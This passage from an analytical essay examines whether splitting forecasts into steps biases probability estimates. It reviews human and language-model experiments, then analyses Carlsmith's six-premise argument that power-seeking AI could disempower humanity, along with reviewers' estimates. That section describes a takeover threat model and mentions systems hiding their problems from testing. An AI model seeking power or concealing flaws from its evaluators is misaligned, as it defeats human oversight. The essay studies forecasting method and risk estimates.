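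The combined estimates were more reliable, in that they changed less when the students repeated the questionnaire. They were also more accurate on a quadratic scoring rule, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). The researchers attributed this to combining several estimates, which cancels some of the random error and makes the answers less extreme. The second effect helped because the direct estimates were too extreme. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, an earlier mathematical analysis, shows how the random error in a combined estimate depends on the errors in its parts.

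This is good evidence that splitting a probability can help, but a weighted average behaves differently from a product. In the city example, the answer must lie between 40% and 90%, and hedging on those two figures only makes the answer more cautious. In a chain, each step lowers the product, and hedging on several likely steps can make a probable outcome look improbable. The result supports considering what happens if a step fails, which a plain chain leaves out, but it is little evidence on whether a product of six or ten steps is accurate.

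### Estimating quantities

Most evidence in favour of splitting comes from questions such as how much tobacco the United States produced in a year. Researchers usually measure accuracy with an error ratio, which divides the larger of the estimate and the true answer by the smaller. A perfect estimate scores 1, and one that is five times too high or too low scores 5.

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 business students up to five estimation questions. Half answered directly, and half answered a series of smaller questions, whose answers the researchers then combined. To estimate how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970, for example, the second group estimated the population, the average family size, the share of families with cameras, the share of those with Polaroid cameras, the number of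 packs each owner used and the share that was colour film.

The split version did worse in only one of 13 comparisons, and only by a tiny amount. It did significantly better in nine. The gains were largest on the questions that people found hardest. In a group that answered all five questions for a possible cash prize, the median error ratio for the number of American families was 1.3 with either method. With the split version, it fell from 18 to 7.4 for tobacco and from 831 to 148 for the number of postcards that high-school students sent to a radio contest, though the postcard estimates were still very inaccurate.

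MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, argued that splitting a question into parts helps only when the answer is both uncertain and very large. They first re-examined data from a 1988 study, where splitting cut the typical error ratio from 99 to 3 on six problems of this kind but raised it from 1.8 to 2.3 on five easier ones. They then ran a new experiment in which 280 people answered some of ten questions, either directly or in parts.

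| Question | True answer | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
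| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting clearly helped with area, car accidents and wheat. The differences for shoes, pants and *TV Guide* were small enough to be due to chance. For Argentine immigrants, splitting made the answers nearly ten times worse, apparently because people disagreed as much about each part as about the total. The median estimate of the US population, one of the parts, was wrong by a factor of about two, although the figure was easy to look up. Whether splitting helped therefore probably depended less on the size of the answer than on whether the parts were easier to estimate than the whole. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend checking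 this in advance by asking a small group to estimate both the whole and the parts, then comparing how widely the answers vary.

Splitting a question into parts also made people a little less overconfident. Those who answered directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but only 11% were. Those who answered in parts expected 33%, and 9% were. The gap shrank because they were less confident, but their answers were no more likely to be within 10% of the truth.

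In *Divide and conquer*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) asked people for a range of possible values, including a middle value, for each of several almanac quantities. Some people estimated the quantity directly, some estimated parts that the researchers had chosen, and some chose their own parts. Neither way of splitting significantly improved the accuracy of the middle values or the calibration of the ranges. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, the participants had said that the parts were easier to estimate than the whole, so people can find the parts easier without their estimates improving.

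The direction of the error did change. Direct estimates tended to be too low, and estimates made from parts tended to be too high. The results for men's pants in MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment look similar. The true answer was 124 million, but about three-quarters of the direct estimates were below 100 million, while about three-quarters of the estimates made from parts were above 117 million. Two methods can therefore have similar average errors and still differ in a predictable direction.

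Henrion and colleagues also found that people who chose their own parts did no better than those who used the researchers' parts, which is some evidence against the suggestion that splitting fails because researchers impose the wrong parts. In a small trial by Armstrong and colleagues, 11 students who split two problems themselves did slightly worse than 11 who received a ready-made split, though the difference was not statistically significant. Letting forecasters choose their own steps may have other advantages, but these results give no reason to expect it to improve accuracy.

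Splitting a task into parts that add up has also given mixed results. In *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, programming students estimated how long they would take to finish a project and each of its subtasks. Almost half of the actual times fell in parts of the estimated ranges that the students had given only a 1% chance. Splitting the project into subtasks did not widen the ranges.

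### From quantities to probabilities

The successes with quantities are impressive, but there are several reasons to doubt that they apply to a chain of probabilities.

Direct estimates of large quantities have far more room for error than estimates of probability. In the three cases where MacGregor and Armstrong found a clear gain, the direct estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 30 to 90. If an event has a true probability of 40%, no estimate can be more than two and a half times too high. A whole-event estimate can be 30 times too high only when the event is rare. MacGregor and Armstrong noted that very small numbers could also count as extreme, such as an American's chance of dying of botulism next year, about one in 100 million. They expected people to overestimate such numbers, but none of their questions had an answer that small. Fischhoff's results for the rarest spinner sets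 fit that expectation.

People estimating a quantity in steps also tend to know some of the parts already. The first step in the Polaroid question is the population of the United States, which most people know roughly and a researcher can supply. Someone forecasting a new kind of event usually has no such figure for any step.

Errors are less likely to cancel when people multiply the probabilities of likely steps than when they multiply estimates of quantities. A student estimating how much film each camera owner uses can easily guess too high or too low, so the error may offset one in another estimate. If a step has a true chance of 95%, however, an estimate can be at most five percentage points too high but dozens of points too low. In *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, MacGregor warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

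The direction of error found for quantities doesn't carry over to probabilities either. Henrion and colleagues found that splitting led to overestimates of quantities, while Yudkowsky claims that it leads to underestimates of probability. Both can be true, because people asked directly for an unfamiliar number seem to stay too close to moderate values, so they underestimate huge quantities and overestimate tiny probabilities. Splitting removes much of this error but adds the errors made in estimating the parts.

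### What reviewers concluded

Lawrence and colleagues reviewed research on judgmental forecasting in 2006 and were surprised by how few studies had compared splitting a forecast into parts with forecasting the whole directly. The successes they described mostly involved time series, such as monthly sales. In one study, people who estimated the trend, seasonal pattern and random variation separately made better forecasts than people who extended the series directly. Lawrence and colleagues thought that many other proposals for splitting rested on "an act of faith", or on its leaving a record that forecasters can use to defend their answers.

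They also repeated Goodwin and Wright's 1993 warning that splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are harder to think about or less familiar than the whole, or if answering so many questions tires people out. The Argentine immigrants are a good example. In forecasting, whether a bill will become law this year might be a more familiar question than whether a committee will amend it, given that it has already passed one vote and one party's leader has changed.

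*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, centres on the quotation from Lawrence and colleagues. Its author was looking for evidence on multiplying conditional probabilities for yes-or-no questions, and pointed out that splitting a sales series into trend and season is a very different task. The LessWrong version is called *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*. The author changed the title on the Forum after a reader remarked that the evidence against splitting was just as weak.

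One reader suggested that people who split a question probably spend longer thinking, so any improvement might come from the extra effort. The 1975 experiment partly tests this, because Armstrong and colleagues told one group to use a full 15 minutes whichever version of the question they had. In that group, splitting still reduced the typical error for tobacco from a factor of 9.0 to 5.7. In a group with no such instruction, the error fell from a factor of 103 to 2.1. Effort may therefore explain part of the benefit, although the two groups also differed in other ways, including the number and order of the questions.

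Another reader argued that splitting must work for sports, since the natural way to estimate a team's chance of winning the World Cup is to work through its matches. As in Kaufman's website example, there is plenty of data on similar steps. A third reader looked for trials of the superforecasting project's advice to forecasters, which includes breaking questions down, and found none that tested it.

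The post proposed a quick experiment. Four forecasters would divide 70 questions among themselves, spend 20 minutes on each, break a random half into steps, and finish in under six hours. This would be better than nothing, but it is probably too small. Suppose the squared-error scores for individual forecasts have a standard deviation of about 0.2, where always answering 50% would score 0.25. The two methods' average scores would then have to differ by about 0.1 to stand out from chance, which is more than most improvements in forecasting method could achieve. A useful test would need hundreds of questions, or would have people forecast each question both ways. It would also need enough long chains of steps and rare outcomes, because the two methods should differ most there.

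### Which errors follow which way of asking

The table below combines these experiments with the earlier ones on marbles, medical cases and scenarios. "Known chances" covers tasks where researchers could calculate or look up the right answer. "Real forecasts" covers events that had not yet happened when people judged them. "No direct evidence" marks cells where none of these experiments compared estimates with the truth.

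| How people estimate | Error with known chances | Error in real forecasts | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole event alone | "All of these" too high, by the largest factor for rare events; "at least one of these" too low | Calibration similar to that of calculated forecasts; no direct evidence on direction | Strong for games of chance, weak for forecasts |
| Whole event after its parts | Still too high, but less so when people can see their estimates for the parts | No direct evidence on accuracy; answers conflict less often with the parts | Moderate for marbles and spinners |
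| Parts judged without conditions, then multiplied | Close to right for independent spinners | No direct evidence; arithmetic implies too low a product if the steps tend to happen together | Weak, because it rests on group averages |
| Parts judged given earlier steps, then multiplied | No direct evidence for chains of several steps | About as well calibrated as whole-event forecasts; no direct evidence on direction | Weak, from one study of 36 students |
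| Separate routes listed, then added | Total sometimes closer to the truth, as with natural deaths, and sometimes far too high, as with heart-attack outcomes | Totals for rival outcomes above 100%, with no gain in accuracy in Tetlock's exercises | Strong that lists change estimates, weak on whether they improve them |

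## Do language models make the same errors?

Language models now produce many forecasts, and some developers have them split a question into parts. Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, can answer a question directly or average its answers over several possible explanations. If models make the same errors as people, their forecasts will depend on which method they use. Models are easier to test than people because a researcher can ask the same model about the whole event and each part in separate sessions, where it can't see its other answers.

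### Current models

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current models in this way. In one problem, three news sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees how often each was right before. One of them, the Vigoum Gazette, reports that the plant will stay open. The true chance that the Gazette is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless, so the overall chance is the weighted average, 30.7%. Potash asked for each of these probabilities separately and checked whether the model's answer for the overall chance matched the average implied by its other answers.

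The table gives the results in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't. On this scale, going from 1% to 2% is about as large a change as going from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Average gap between direct and split answers | Error of direct answer | Error of split answer | Split answer closer to the truth |
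|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 40% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 49% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 44% |

The two most coherent models gave answers that differed from their own split answers by less than two percentage points on average. All seven models did almost perfectly on simple problems that gave every number. The gaps were largest when the problem described the sources only in words, such as "usually", and the claim was a conjunction.

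The models erred in different directions on the conjunctions. When the problem stated the numbers, Haiku's direct answers were 0.22 higher than its split answers on average. When the problem used words, DeepSeek's direct answers were 0.19 higher than its split answers, but Gemini's were 0.32 lower. The Haiku and DeepSeek results resemble people's overestimation of conjunctions.

In half of the comparisons on these claims, the split answer is a two-step chain. The model estimates the chance that one part is true and the chance that the whole claim is true given that part. If that part is false, the whole claim must be false. Two steps are too few to show what happens over six or ten. Potash also used only problems with true probabilities between 10% and 90%, which excludes the rare conjunctions that people overestimate most.

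Splitting didn't reliably make the answers more accurate, and which answer was better depended on the model. When Gemini's two answers were far apart, the split one was closer to the truth 64% of the time, compared with 28% for Haiku, though these figures come from only 25 and 32 cases. A large gap is still a useful warning. Direct answers that were far from the split ones had two to five times the error of those that agreed, partly because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

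Potash also asked some questions in three wordings. GLM's gaps mostly changed direction with the wording, so averaging several answers would remove much of its incoherence. Gemini's gaps often stayed the same for a given problem, which averaging wouldn't fix. Having the models reason longer about the same question made no detectable difference.

### Forecasts of real events

Potash's problems are invented, but Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with access to web search, on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of yes-or-no questions about real future events. For each question, another model wrote related ones, including questions about the opposite event, sets of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, and broader or narrower versions of the event, such as a candidate winning by at least 1% or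 at least 5%.

GPT-5.1 forecast each question separately, and its answers often conflicted. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but the root-mean-square error in the total was about 22 percentage points. For sets of three or more outcomes, it was about 47 points. This measure gives large errors extra weight and doesn't show whether the totals were above 100%, as they were for the Tel Aviv physicians' heart-attack estimates.

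Yuan and colleagues then trained a smaller model to read a group of related forecasts, along with the reasoning behind each, and produce new ones. This cut incoherence by 82% to 90%. It also improved the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, from 0.152 to 0.138.

Changing the forecasts to the nearest coherent set removed all the incoherence but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%, compared with 9.3% for the trained model. A language model without the training also removed all the incoherence, but made the score 4.0% worse. When the trained model was given the forecasts without the reasoning, its improvement fell to 2.7%, so the reasoning seems to help it judge which of two conflicting forecasts to change. Averaging ten forecasts of the same question improved the score by 6.6%, so removing random variation may account for much of the trained model's gain.

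### Earlier models

The first tests of this kind found more human-like errors. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 to estimate probabilities for 24 pairs of events, such as "rainy" and "cold". They combined the estimates into sums that should come to zero, as Costello and Watts did with people. As with people, the sums that added more estimates than they subtracted were too high, and the error grew with the imbalance. A pull towards 50% would produce this pattern. Larger models were more coherent, but none was perfectly coherent.

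*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten checks to forecasts of real events. The table shows how often o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed five of them. A failure is an inconsistency at least as bad as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance.

| What the forecasts should satisfy | Failures, questions from forecasting sites | Failures, questions from news articles |
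|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58% | 52% |
| "A and B" is within the possible range | 24% | 23% |
| "A or B" is within the possible range | 48% | 48% |
| A × (B given A) equals "A and B" | 41% | 66% |
| A three-step product equals "A and B and C" | 30% | 54% |

The last two rows compare a whole-event estimate with a step-by-step one. The two often disagreed, but the rows don't show which was higher or closer to the truth. The "A and B" check is easier to pass because it accepts any figure in a range. The "A or B" check also accepts a range, but o1-mini failed it twice as often. People have trouble with "or" too, although failing this check could mean that the estimate was too high or too low.

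Models that did better on the two-step check also tended to make more accurate forecasts. The correlation between their incoherence and their Brier scores was 0.92 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 for questions from news articles. For the "or" check, it was only 0.14 and −0.24. Paleka and colleagues tested few models, and more capable models may well be better at both coherence and forecasting. When they adjusted the forecasts of a small model, GPT-4o mini, to satisfy some of the rules, the forecasts became more coherent on those rules but not reliably more accurate. They also point out that a model that always answered 50% would pass several of the checks.

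The Linda problem is a poor test for language models because their training text almost certainly includes it along with the answer. Models can still get such problems wrong. *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025) reports that the models it tested often chose the wrong answer in a conjunction task. Familiarity with a puzzle can also mislead a model. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) uses a version of the Linda problem in which the description states that she is active in the feminist movement, and the question is whether she is more likely to be active in it or to be a bank teller. This question is trivial, but the paper includes the answer from OpenAI's o1 among its examples of models confusing an altered puzzle with the original.

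### Splitting questions with known outcomes

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) used 500 questions about events in late 2025 to compare forecasts made with and without splitting each question into smaller ones. In both versions, GPT-5 did the research and Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the final probability. In the split version, a model also wrote three to five smaller questions to help answer the main one. GPT-5 researched and forecast these, and Gemini saw the results before answering.

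The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 with splitting. In repeated resamples of the questions, the split version scored better 94.4% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. It is less clear that splitting caused it, because the split version also involved more research, most of it done two days later.

The improvement came entirely from better calibration. Calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, while resolution worsened slightly, from 0.091 to 0.083. Seeing the smaller questions seems to have led Gemini to give more suitable probabilities without making it better at telling which events would happen.

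Gemini also didn't multiply any probabilities. The smaller questions were evidence for it to consider, not steps that all had to happen, so the result is little evidence about the multiple-stage fallacy. No known study tests the fallacy directly by having models multiply the conditional probabilities of several steps and comparing the products with real outcomes. ForecastBench would suit such a test because it includes questions about whether two events will both happen.

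The full set of 1,499 questions suggests that multiplying models' forecasts for each step could sometimes give too high an estimate. The average forecast was between 37% and 42%, depending on the model, but only 29% of the events happened. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution had announced plans to do something, it almost never did so within the next three months. A forecaster who rated several such plans as likely and multiplied the probabilities would get an estimate that was much too high.

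### Reconciling forecasts and correcting for hedging

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that addresses two other problems with a model's answers, which vary and stay too close to 50%. The paper found the system statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. But Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, reports in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that superforecasters still led the best AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 in April 2026 on questions from forecasting platforms. Always answering 50% scores 50 on that scale.

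The system runs ten copies of a model, each of which researches and forecasts the question independently. A supervisor, also a language model, then looks for where they disagree and searches for information to settle the disagreements. Its forecast replaces the average of the ten only when it reports high confidence in the change. On 498 questions, the Brier score was 0.1182 for a single forecast, 0.1140 for the average and 0.1125 with the supervisor, so most of the gain came from averaging. Supervisors that read the ten forecasts without doing more research did worse than averaging, partly because they gave too much weight to unusual opinions.

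The supervisor compares several forecasts of one event, while the model that Yuan and colleagues trained compares forecasts of related events. Neither checks a whole-event estimate against the product of the steps' probabilities, though a supervisor could, by researching the steps that contribute most to the difference between the two.

Alur and colleagues found that models often give around 60% to events that deserve about 85%, and suggest that training models to please human raters may cause this. They correct for it with Platt scaling, which here multiplies the log-odds of each forecast by about 1.73. This moves forecasts away from 50%, so 60% becomes 67%, 80% becomes 92% and 20% becomes 8%. The correction improved the average forecast's score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger gain than the supervisor's.

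Alur and colleagues tested the correction on single questions, not on chains of steps. For a chain, the result depends on whether the forecaster corrects each step before multiplying or corrects the product. The table is an illustrative calculation using the same factor of 1.73.

| Model's forecasts for the steps | Product without correction | Correct each step, then multiply | Multiply, then correct the product |
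|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 80% | 33% | 65% | 22% |
| Six at 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.08% |
| Three at 20% | 0.8% | 0.06% | 0.02% |

If a model hedges on each step, the steps need correcting, not their product. The correction moves estimates away from 50%. In the first row, hedging has already made the product too low, and correcting the product would lower it further. For a chain of likely steps, correcting each step raises the product, while the same correction lowers a whole-event estimate of, say, 40%. This may bring the two closer together.

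If a correction is slightly too strong, its error also compounds. Suppose a model gives 82% to steps that really have a 90% chance, and the correction raises each estimate to about 93%. For ten steps, the product rises from 14% to 50%, while the true chance is 35%.

The correction can also make coherent forecasts incoherent. If a model gives each of three possible outcomes a one-third chance, the correction lowers each to 23%, for a total of only 69%. When Yuan and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT-5.1's forecasts, its incoherence on sets of outcomes that should add up to 100% grew by 28%, and its Brier score became 1.7% worse. The correction also can't fix a general tendency to expect that things will happen, like the one Bosse and colleagues found. If a model gives 60% to an event with a 45% chance, the correction raises the forecast to 67%, which makes it worse. Before correcting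 the steps in a chain, a forecaster would need to know how far that model's forecasts had been from the actual frequencies on similar questions.

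## Published AI catastrophe estimates: the product and the overall figure

Comparing the two kinds of estimate for AI catastrophe requires forecasters who judge both the individual steps and the whole event. Few published forecasts include both. The largest collection comes from two groups of reviewers who gave their own probabilities for each of the six premises of a 2021 argument and for the outcome.

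### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines one route to catastrophe, in which people lose control of AI systems that seek power. It defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. This includes extinction, and could include humanity surviving without any control over what happens next.

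The premises are about what Carlsmith called APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware), which outperform the best humans at some tasks that give people power, such as scientific research or business strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve. He counted such a system as misaligned if problems with its objectives would lead it to seek power in unintended ways in the situations it would actually meet.

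| Premise, by 2070 | Chance, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
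| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He gave alignment difficulty 40% because he expected it to be very hard to make a system safe in every possible situation, but perhaps not in the situations it would actually face. He also expected testing to reveal many problems, unless the system hid them. Conditioning mattered most at the next premise, that a serious failure would occur. If strong incentives exist and misaligned systems are much easier to build, companies are probably already building tempting but dangerous systems, so he thought a serious failure became much more likely. He still had doubts because smaller incidents would have warned people first and everyone involved would want to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake.

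Carlsmith asked readers to hold these numbers very lightly. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which of them changed. Small increases would have been enough, since raising the geometric mean of the six original figures from 61% to 68% brings the product to 10%.

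### His warnings about the method

Carlsmith knew of Yudkowsky's argument and Kaufman's reply to it, and he warned that his own estimate could be biased by conditioning poorly on earlier steps, being reluctant to give high probabilities, and leaving out some routes to catastrophe. But he added that an argument with only one or two premises can also mislead, by hiding how many things have to happen.

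To see whether the number of premises mattered, he rewrote the argument with three. He gave 65% to the first, 35% to a version of alignment difficulty that no longer assumed strong incentives, and 20% to an existential catastrophe following from these. The product is 4.6%, slightly lower than with six premises. If using more premises had lowered his estimate, the shorter version should have given a higher figure. But he wrote the shorter version after getting used to the longer one and tried to keep the two consistent, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference.

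He also reversed the argument, giving the chance at each stage that things would go well. In the six-premise version, each figure is 100% minus the original, so the 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe follows from the original estimates and is not an independent check on them.

Carlsmith accepted that a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. Someone might build a power-seeking system out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. A system outside his definition of APS might also seek power. The product of the premises' probabilities is therefore a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He would have raised his 5% by a percentage point or two to allow for these cases, though he called that adjustment unprincipled.

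The 5% figure is a lower bound only if the six estimates are right. If they are too high, the true probability could easily be below 5%. The figure also doesn't measure overall risk from AI, because Carlsmith left out catastrophes that don't involve power-seeking by AI, such as those in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people.

Two of his other doubts pointed towards a lower figure. The argument describes a very specific future, and he thought such visions were usually wrong. Most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues, who were unusually worried about AI. He tried to allow for this when choosing his numbers, but he had no exact way to do so.

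### A newer version and a shared assumption

Carlsmith published another version of the argument in 2025. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates it with the same six premises and the same deadline of 2070. He notes that Carlsmith still makes each premise conditional on the ones before. Thorstad drops the conditions because he is examining the reasoning and doesn't multiply probabilities. Anyone who wants to attach probabilities to his version would have to restore the conditions.

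Thorstad, a philosopher who reviewed the original report, argues that two of the premises depend on instrumental convergence, the claim that power is useful for achieving almost any goal. If this is true, designers will struggle to find useful goals that don't give a system a reason to seek power, which supports the premise about how difficult alignment is. Instrumental convergence also supports the next premise, that misaligned systems will seek power.

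Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this is enough. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument requires AI systems that want power so much that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it. He thinks the examples of AI systems pursuing the wrong goal, such as one that learned to collect keys when it should have opened chests, fall far short of showing this.

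This shared assumption makes the conditional probabilities harder to judge, in the way AronT described. If the alignment difficulty premise turned out to be true, convergence would look more plausible, so someone who had doubted convergence should be less sceptical about the next premise. Thorstad seems to have adjusted in this way in his review, where he gave alignment difficulty 0.1% and the next premise, high-impact failures, 30%.

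He then gave disempowerment a probability of only 0.5%, even after assuming that AI systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage. A critic might suspect that he had not fully imagined that world, although he also doubted that disempowerment would be permanent. This makes little practical difference, because an estimate of 50% would have raised his product a hundredfold to only 0.002%.

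### Twelve reviewers

Twelve researchers, including Thorstad, gave their own probabilities when they reviewed the report. They also gave an overall probability of catastrophe by 2070, which they did not have to calculate from the premises. The table includes the ten who gave figures for at least five of the six premises, with the product of each researcher's premise estimates added.

| Reviewer | Time-lines | Incen-tives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disem-powerment | Cata-strophe | Product | Stated overall |
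|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
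| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 1.7% | 2% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |

The two right-hand columns agree in nine of the ten rows, allowing for rounding. People who judged the whole event separately would almost never match their own product this closely, so the reviewers must have multiplied. Nate Soares probably multiplied too. He objected to the structure of the argument and used only three figures, which multiply to 77%, and he gave an overall probability above 77%. The table therefore can't show whether multiplying gives lower answers than judging the whole event, because almost nobody judged the whole event separately.

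Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, is the exception. His premises multiply to 44%, but he put the overall chance at 65%. He raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a concern in his review, and he argued for deferring at least a little to people more pessimistic than himself. He gave the timelines premise 77%, so if catastrophe requires APS systems, the other five premises together would need a probability of 84% to reach his total. His figures for them multiply to 57%. He may have thought he had set several of those figures too low, or he may have counted catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, and in that case his answers would be coherent.

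The forecaster Eli Lifland gave an overall figure of 30% for the argument, the same as his product, but 35% to 40% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI in any way. These two figures are for different events, so the gap between them is not evidence of a bias in the step-by-step method.

The differences between reviewers are much larger than either of these gaps. Soares's overall figure is nearly four million times Thorstad's. Some of the disagreement is about a single premise. Lifland's 75% for alignment difficulty is 750 times Thorstad's 0.1%. David Wallace was more pessimistic than Carlsmith about what would happen after APS systems arrived, but gave them only a 10% chance of arriving by 2070. A reader who now considers their arrival certain, and leaves the later premises unchanged, would raise Wallace's product from 1.7% to 17% and Carlsmith's from 5.1% to 7.9%.

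### The superforecasters' answers

The second group of reviewers were superforecasters recruited by Good Judgment. Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith, paid for the project with a $231,000 contract. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them classed as AI experts, gave probabilities for the premises and the overall outcome without seeing one another's answers. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another and revise their forecasts, and other superforecasters joined in. A final round of updates followed in May 2023.

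Their survey explained that the structure might bias people towards low numbers. After respondents had multiplied their probabilities for the premises, it asked whether the result differed significantly from the probability they would have given the same outcome when judging it directly, and in which direction.

This comparison is better than most because both estimates are of the same event, catastrophe in a world where all six premises are true. But the superforecasters had already judged every step and had just read why the product might be too low, which could have led them to report a higher direct estimate. The public spreadsheet of their forecasts has no column for the answers, and nobody appears to have published a count of them.

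The spreadsheet gives each person's premise probabilities and overall figure from the first round, so they can be compared as the first group's were. For 13 of the 21, the overall figure equals the product of the probabilities, allowing for rounding. Four can't be classified because one skipped a premise, one wrote "less than 1%" for the total, one gave two very different totals, and one gave estimates under two definitions of strategic awareness, which Carlsmith averaged. The other four gave overall figures that clearly differ from their products.

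| Superforecaster | Product of the premises | Stated overall |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |

Three of the four gave an overall figure higher than their product, as Yudkowsky would expect. But the two largest gaps, both from AI experts, look like misunderstandings. Each expert's overall figure is identical to their probability of disempowerment given all the earlier premises, so they may have confused the two questions or meant their answer about disempowerment to be unconditional. AI expert 9 also gave only a 10% chance that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, so their overall figure of 15% can't be the chance that all six premises are true. Of the other two people, one gave an overall figure higher than their product and the other gave a lower one.

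Misreading may have affected other answers too. On the last premise, nine of the 20 people who gave a single figure said 95% or more, and seven said 20% or less. Moral disagreement could explain some of the split. As Thorstad points out, someone could deny that a future without humans would be catastrophic because our successors might be wiser than us. But some of the very low answers, including one of 0.1%, may come from people who forgot that the question assumed humanity had already lost power. Misreading a single step can change the product by a factor of ten or more, and someone who gives only an overall figure has fewer questions to misread.

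### Why multiplied medians mislead

Good Judgment summarised the forecasts with the median for each question. The table compares the first-round medians with those after the final updates.

| Question | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
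| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

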